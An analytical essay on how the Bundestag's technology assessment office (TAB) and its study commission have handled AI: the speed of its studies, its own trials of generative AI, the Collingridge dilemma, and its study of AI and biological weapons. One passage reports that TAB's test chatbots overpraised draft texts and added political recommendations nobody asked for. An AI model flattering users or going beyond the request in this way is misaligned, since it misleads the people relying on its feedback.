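The Greens wanted the government to start carrying out the recommendations before the commission had finished. In a parliamentary question of 26 March 2020, they argued that the government should act on them continuously, because it might otherwise make decisions that were hard to reverse and ran against the common good. The government replied in April with *Umsetzung der Handlungsempfehlungen aus der ersten Halbzeit der Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz*. It had to answer the question but had no duty to carry out any of the recommendations.

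Some of the commission's members continued to work on AI in parliament. When the research committee dealt with an FDP motion on AI in 2021, its rapporteurs included Steier, Röspel and Petra Sitte of the Left Party, all former members of the commission, according to the Deutscher Bundestag. Their experience was probably useful, but their involvement does not show that the report influenced any decision. A later CDU/CSU motion, the subject of the Bundestag's *Künstliche Intelligenz als Schlüsseltechnologie für Deutschlands Zukunft stärken* (2024), cannot be tied to the report either. Like the commission, it urged Germany to build on its research and industry to develop its own AI, but this view was common by then.

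The German law that most closely matches the commission's recommendations is the Works Council Modernisation Act of June 2021. It allowed works councils to meet by video and removed the requirement to prove that they need outside expertise when they have to assess AI. The commission had recommended both video meetings and easier access to experts eight months earlier. Its report may not have prompted these changes, because the government's 2018 AI strategy had already promoted the early involvement of works councils, and the pandemic had made video meetings an obvious reform. The Act left out the commission's larger demand for works councils to have a say over how much work AI systems create.

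Any influence the study commission had on Germany's position on the EU AI Act is even harder to show. On 8 September 2020, seven weeks before the commission's final report, the governing parties proposed a Bundestag statement on the European Commission's plans. Their motion, *Zukunftstechnologie Künstliche Intelligenz als Erfolgsfaktor für ein starkes und innovatives Europa* (2020), refers to European values and to AI that improves people's lives, much as the study commission did, but such language was widespread in European AI policy at the time.

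The AI Act, adopted in 2024, concentrates its requirements on high-risk uses, as the study commission wanted. But the European Commission had already proposed this in a February 2020 white paper, which the study commission cited, so the European Commission influenced the study commission at least as much as the reverse. The Act also sorts uses into risk categories in advance, and the study commission could not agree on whether to do that. According to a Bundestag committee report, one parliamentary group in the current Bundestag has complained that the government missed some of the deadlines for putting the Act into effect. That group wants a strong, independent AI supervisory authority with enough staff, whereas the study commission wanted to rely mainly on the existing authorities in each sector.

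## Can technology assessment keep up with AI?

TAB's fastest study of AI took 70 days. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and the Bundestag's research committee commissioned a study of it on 10 February 2023 (TAB, *Study launched on the impact of ChatGPT and comparable systems*, 2023). The committee published the study on 21 April, five days before a public hearing on the subject (TAB, *Study on ChatGPT for the German Bundestag*, 2023). Parliament had its study 142 days after ChatGPT's release, and 72 of those days passed before the committee commissioned it.

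*ChatGPT und andere Computermodelle zur Sprachverarbeitung* (Albrecht 2023) attributed the chatbot's abilities to the transformer, a type of neural network that can learn from much more text than earlier types. Albrecht expected such systems to automate part of the work in occupations that computers had hardly affected, but warned that their answers were often false, and hard to check because they were fluent and lacked references. Albrecht therefore considered their use responsible only where users can judge the result or where accuracy matters less. Albrecht also warned of mass-produced disinformation and noted that a few wealthy companies increasingly controlled the technology's development, while public research institutions had a shrinking role.

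These findings have held up fairly well, partly because few of them depended on what one model could do. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March, midway through the work, and Albrecht could take it into account without starting again. But Albrecht was working quickly on a very new technology, and so mainly offered questions for further observation instead of the usual policy options.

TAB also had a head start because the study was part of a project on AI in education that was already under way. Albrecht had been the project's contact person since at least 2021.

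### How long the other studies took

TAB's other work on AI has been much slower. Its deepfakes study ran from November 2022 to October 2025 (EPTA's *Deepfakes*, an entry in the European network's project database). The committee approved the report on 17 December 2025 (TAB's *Deepfakes*, the project page), and TAB announced its publication on 2 March 2026 (TAB's *Deepfakes*, 2026).

The education project is even older. On 27 May 2021, TAB published *Anwendungspotenziale und Herausforderungen von künstlicher Intelligenz in der Bildung*, a call for tenders from outside experts. Their reports were due in February 2022, nine months before ChatGPT came out, so TAB later had to update them. According to *Application potentials and challenges of artificial intelligence in education*, TAB planned to give the final report to the rapporteur group in the third quarter of 2025. In May 2026, TAB still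 listed the project as unfinished.

| Subject | Start | Result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 10 February 2023 | Published 21 April 2023 | 70 days |
| AI and biological weapons | September 2024 | Approved 8 July 2026 | 22 months |
| Deepfakes | November 2022 | Published 2 March 2026 | 40 months |
| AI in education | By May 2021 | Unfinished in May 2026 | At least 5 years |
| AI agents | Approved 24 June 2026 | Due by the end of 2027 | Up to 18 months |

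TAB expected the first projects in the 2026/27 programme to begin later in 2026. It has not given a separate start date for the study of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own.

The approval procedure explains only a small part of these delays. The deepfakes study took about three years to reach the committee, and the remaining steps took about four months. Staffing may explain more of the delay. Albrecht wrote the ChatGPT study and also worked on the deepfakes and education projects, so the quick study may have slowed the other two.

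None of the eight full projects that TAB finished in 2024 and 2025 was about AI. They covered topics such as recycled materials, forests, telemedicine and shipping. AI appeared more often in the shorter formats, including four of the 18 topic briefs. Yet publications on AI and digitalisation were among TAB's most downloaded in both years.

AI can change a lot in the time such a study takes. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a test in which an AI system has to work out unfamiliar interactive environments. At launch, people could solve all of the environments, while the leading models scored under 1 percent. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3 percent with the standard test setup and 100 percent with one adapted to OpenAI's models. A study of AI agents that began in March 2026 and took as long as the biological weapons project would come out in early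 2028.

### Are the reports outdated on arrival?

The American legal scholar Gary Marchant uses the term "pacing problem" for the widening gap between technology and the law that governs it. Critics of OTA similarly complained that its reports were slow. Applied to AI, the argument is that a new generation of models appears before a report on the current one is published, so lawmakers either act on old information or go ahead without the report. Albrecht accepted part of this, writing that the speed of development and the range of possible uses challenged both technology assessment and political institutions.

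TAB has responded by adding shorter formats and watching continuously for new technologies. In the 2026 activity report, its head, Armin Grunwald, described this change as a move from the expert report to the radar. TAB still produces full studies, but it now puts more effort into spotting trends early.

Horizon scanning has worked better than the follow-up. The topic brief *Deepfakes* (Bovenschulte, 2019) introduced the subject to the Bundestag in May 2019, three and a half years before TAB began its study. Although that study was in the short format, it took 40 months. The gap was smaller for AI agents, with 16 months between the topic brief and the decision to commission a study.

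The brief on agents also illustrates the risk of assessing a technology early. *Large Action Models* (Hille, 2025) described software that could operate other programs on a user's behalf by clicking, scrolling and typing. The brief identified the right trend but concentrated on the less important branch of it, "large action models", which combine neural networks with explicit rules, and on products such as the R1, a pocket device from the start-up Rabbit. It only listed agents built on language models, and stated that these needed special programming interfaces, while large action models could use any screen as a person does. But Anthropic had already released a version of Claude in October 2024 that operated a computer from screenshots, with a cursor and keyboard.

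Even so, the brief's questions about consequences were sound, and they apply to an agent of either kind. Hille asked who could see the passwords and personal data that an agent needs, whether third parties could influence its choices, and what would happen to people's ability to solve problems.

The best reply to the charge of slowness is that legal and social questions change more slowly than models, and TAB's deepfakes study supports it. When the study finally came out, Germany still had no law specifically on deepfakes. TAB found gaps in the criminal law on sexualised deepfakes of adults, and reported victims' complaints that the authorities were often reluctant to prosecute. Better image generators don't make either finding obsolete. The delay still mattered, because TAB's findings would have been more useful to members in 2024, when the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents Germany's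 states, introduced a bill on the subject. The United States had also passed a national law on pornographic deepfakes in May 2025.

An office could reduce the problem by separating out the parts of a report that age quickly and updating those. TAB did this on a small scale in 2024, with a new edition of its brief on air taxis. Another option is a very short deadline, such as the two weeks in H.R. 10946, but this suits factual questions better than assessments. The Austrian parliament has chosen something in between. *KI-Agenten* (2025), a six-page paper that ÖAW-ITA produced for it, covered AI agents a year before the Bundestag commissioned its study. TAB's parent institute in Karlsruhe helped to write the paper, so TAB's own organisation already had the expertise.

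### Can AI speed up the assessors?

TAB has been testing since 2024 whether generative AI can help with its own work. Mehler, Albrecht and colleagues (2026) described two of the trials in *Generative AI and parliamentary TA*. In one, they used machine learning to sort more than 1.2 million newspaper and social media posts into topics, and generative AI to summarise them. This helped them find gaps in their manual research, but weeding out the false results took a lot of time.

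For the second trial, the team set up three chatbots to criticise draft texts, in the roles of a scientific advisory board, a policy adviser and a group of citizens. Staff from other European assessment offices tried them in Bern in October 2025. The chatbots were good at finding repetition and hype, but they overpraised the texts and sometimes added political recommendations that nobody had asked for. Some testers thought the chatbots took more time than they saved. Overall, Mehler and colleagues found no significant time savings in complex work, though AI saved time on small repetitive jobs such as translation. Later models may do better, but someone will still have to check the results.

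In November 2025 TAB (2025) issued rules for this work, which also bind the outside experts it commissions:

- Only people can be authors, and they are fully responsible for any AI output they use.
- Staff must check all output, and must not rely on AI as the only source for anything they publish.
- Publications must disclose which tools the authors used and for what, apart from spelling and grammar checks.
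- AI may not decide how TAB rates bids, expert reports or studies.
- Staff may not, for now, use agents that log in to password-protected services on their behalf.

TAB will reconsider the ban on such agents when human oversight of them has improved. Its cautious rules limit how much time AI can save, but TAB has good reason to accept that because its value to parliament depends on trust. A single invented source in a report that all parliamentary groups had adopted would damage that trust more than a late report would.

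### The Collingridge dilemma

Faster assessment alone would not solve a more basic problem that the British scholar David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology's effects are hard to foresee while it is easy to change, and by the time people know its effects, industries and habits have formed around it, making it hard to change. One of Collingridge's examples was an early British royal commission on the motor car, which thought the worst problem would be dust from untarred roads.

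AI makes both halves of the dilemma worse. Even developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, and adoption can be very fast. According to Albrecht, ChatGPT reportedly had 100 million monthly users by 2 February 2023, eight days before the Bundestag's committee commissioned its study. Schools and universities were already debating which kinds of exam could still be used.

Because people make decisions about new technology without knowing its effects, Collingridge advised choosing options that are easy to correct. Mistakes in such options show up quickly and cost little to reverse, and nobody depends on a single path. Audley Genus and Andy Stirling argued in the journal *Research Policy* in 2018 that this part of his work deserved more attention than it had received. On this view, an assessment office can compare how easily parliament could reverse each option, and tell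 members which signs of trouble to watch for, without having to predict AI's effects.

TAB applied much the same idea in its study of AI and biological weapons. The study's English summary, *Biotechnology and artificial intelligence*, proposes an "if-then" strategy in which a panel of experts keeps reassessing the risks and the authorities tighten or relax safeguards based on its findings. This approach is limited because some mistakes cannot be undone. A company cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it, and nobody can recall an engineered virus. TAB recognised this and recommended considering further precautions without waiting for complete evidence.

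Others have tried to get around the dilemma by moving assessment into the development process. In constructive technology assessment, which began in the Netherlands in the 1980s, developers, users and people the technology may affect discuss its likely effects before the design is fixed. Johan Schot and Arie Rip, who surveyed the approach in 1997, wanted these discussions to change the design. Real-time technology assessment, which David Guston and Daniel Sarewitz proposed in the United States in 2002, places social scientists alongside a research programme from the start. The social scientists study comparable past technologies, map where the research is going, follow public attitudes and help researchers reconsider their choices.

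Both methods need developers who let outsiders take part and are willing to change their plans. A parliament can require this in research it funds. It has much less influence over a handful of private companies, most of them abroad, that are competing to release the next model. The methods describe well what frontier AI companies should do, but the Bundestag cannot put them into practice through TAB.

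Grunwald has developed another response, hermeneutic technology assessment, which studies the expectations people attach to a technology. It suits the early stage, when there are few effects to measure but politicians and investors already act on promises. TAB asked for this kind of analysis in 2021, when German schools hardly used AI. It wanted experts to examine what developers hoped to achieve and the ideas of education behind those hopes. Such analysis can keep parliament from funding a technology just because it is fashionable, but it cannot predict whether the promises will come true.

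### Can an office assess a technology that has no single use?

A conventional assessment begins by deciding what to include. This is fairly easy for offshore wind farms but harder for AI, because the same model can write a school essay, diagnose a patient or help attack a computer network. If a model's effects depend on how it is used, a study of "AI" will be either endless or vague. Albrecht wrote in 2023 that opportunities and risks could be weighed against each other only for concrete applications, so the study used scenarios, such as a chatbot for people with psychological problems or one that answers citizens' questions to public authorities.

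The usual approach is to assess AI sector by sector, as most of TAB's projects do. The 2026/27 programme includes AI in healthcare, in culture and the media, and in the humanities and social sciences. These studies can examine the laws and institutions that matter in each field. But risks common to several fields may be left out of every study, as general-purpose models were when the Bundestag's study commission divided AI by field of use.

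TAB's biological weapons project tests whether it is better to set the boundaries around one possible harm. The defence committee proposed the topic, and TAB looked at how three kinds of technology could contribute to that harm: language models that supply knowledge, specialised models that design proteins or pathogens, and automated laboratories. It then examined where governments could intervene, from export controls to the companies that make DNA to order.

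The result is more useful than a chapter on AI in a general biotechnology report would have been. TAB found it unlikely, on current data, that AI makes it substantially easier for people with little or no expertise to develop biological weapons, but left open how much it could help trained biologists. It also found that AI can redesign toxins to evade DNA manufacturers' checks, although many of the redesigned proteins may no longer work. The policy options it presents include mandatory checks on orders and customers throughout the EU. A specialist in only AI or only biology might have missed that the best point to intervene is when a digital design is turned into a physical molecule.

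Organising a study around a harm works only if somebody has already identified the harm. It is less suited to dangers that come from AI's general abilities, such as an agent that pursues aims its operators did not intend. These dangers also have no obvious sponsor in parliament, because its specialist committees are mostly organised by policy field. The study of AI agents is the best chance in the current programme to cover them, if TAB does not limit it to convenience and data protection.

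Assessment offices can also divide the work on a broad subject. In 2024 EPTA's members wrote a joint report on AI and democracy for their conference in Oslo. It covered AI's effects on elections and public debate, its use by parliaments and public authorities, and ways to keep it under democratic control. TAB wrote the chapter on Germany and gave the Bundestag a German version of the summary.

The report is good evidence that technology assessment offices can compare how different countries deal with a subject that cuts across sectors, and do so within the network's yearly cycle. Any one office would find it hard to produce such a comparison. But the network chooses a new theme each year, and in 2025 it turned to energy. This yearly format can take stock of AI at one moment, but someone else has to monitor it over time.

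### Can they assess models they cannot examine?

Companies own the most capable AI models and may use them internally for months before releasing them, if they release them at all. An assessor who sees only the public version may underestimate what upcoming models can do. Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that even auditors with access to a model cannot examine it rigorously if they can only put questions to it, without seeing its inner workings or how the company trained it.

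The biological weapons project had this problem throughout. TAB based its analysis on public knowledge and papers it commissioned from experts. Several of the studies it reviewed had tested whether language models help people plan an attack. Outsiders could hardly verify these studies, according to the Bundestag's *Biotechnologie und künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), because the researchers often did not disclose the tasks, the original data or the graders' qualifications, usually for security reasons.

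The public evidence was also old. In the first large laboratory trial, students with little or no biology experience attempted basic steps towards making a relatively simple virus, and language models helped them no more than ordinary internet tools did. The trial used models from mid-2025, which were about a year old when the committee approved the report. TAB noted that newer models might change the result and called for more such trials. The report's finding about inexperienced people is therefore the part most likely to become outdated, while the case for checking DNA orders depends much less on which model is best.

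Defenders of technology assessment can reply that its main task is to ask what would follow if a technology worked, who would benefit or suffer, and what parliament could do about it, not to measure a model's abilities. TAB, for example, does not run its own fusion experiments. Government bodies can supply the technical evidence. Britain's AI Security Institute tests some models before their release, and the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models since August 2026.

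This division of labour is sensible, but Britain's AI Security Institute is part of a government department, and the Commission is the EU's executive. If TAB depends on their findings, parliament again relies on the executive for its facts. The institute also depends largely on companies' cooperation, which gives it a reason to be careful about what it publishes.

Parliaments could reduce this dependence by giving their assessors a legal right to see the test results, including those for models that companies have not released. TAB would need new rules to use such a right, because its finished reports become public Bundestag papers and some of the results would be too dangerous to publish.
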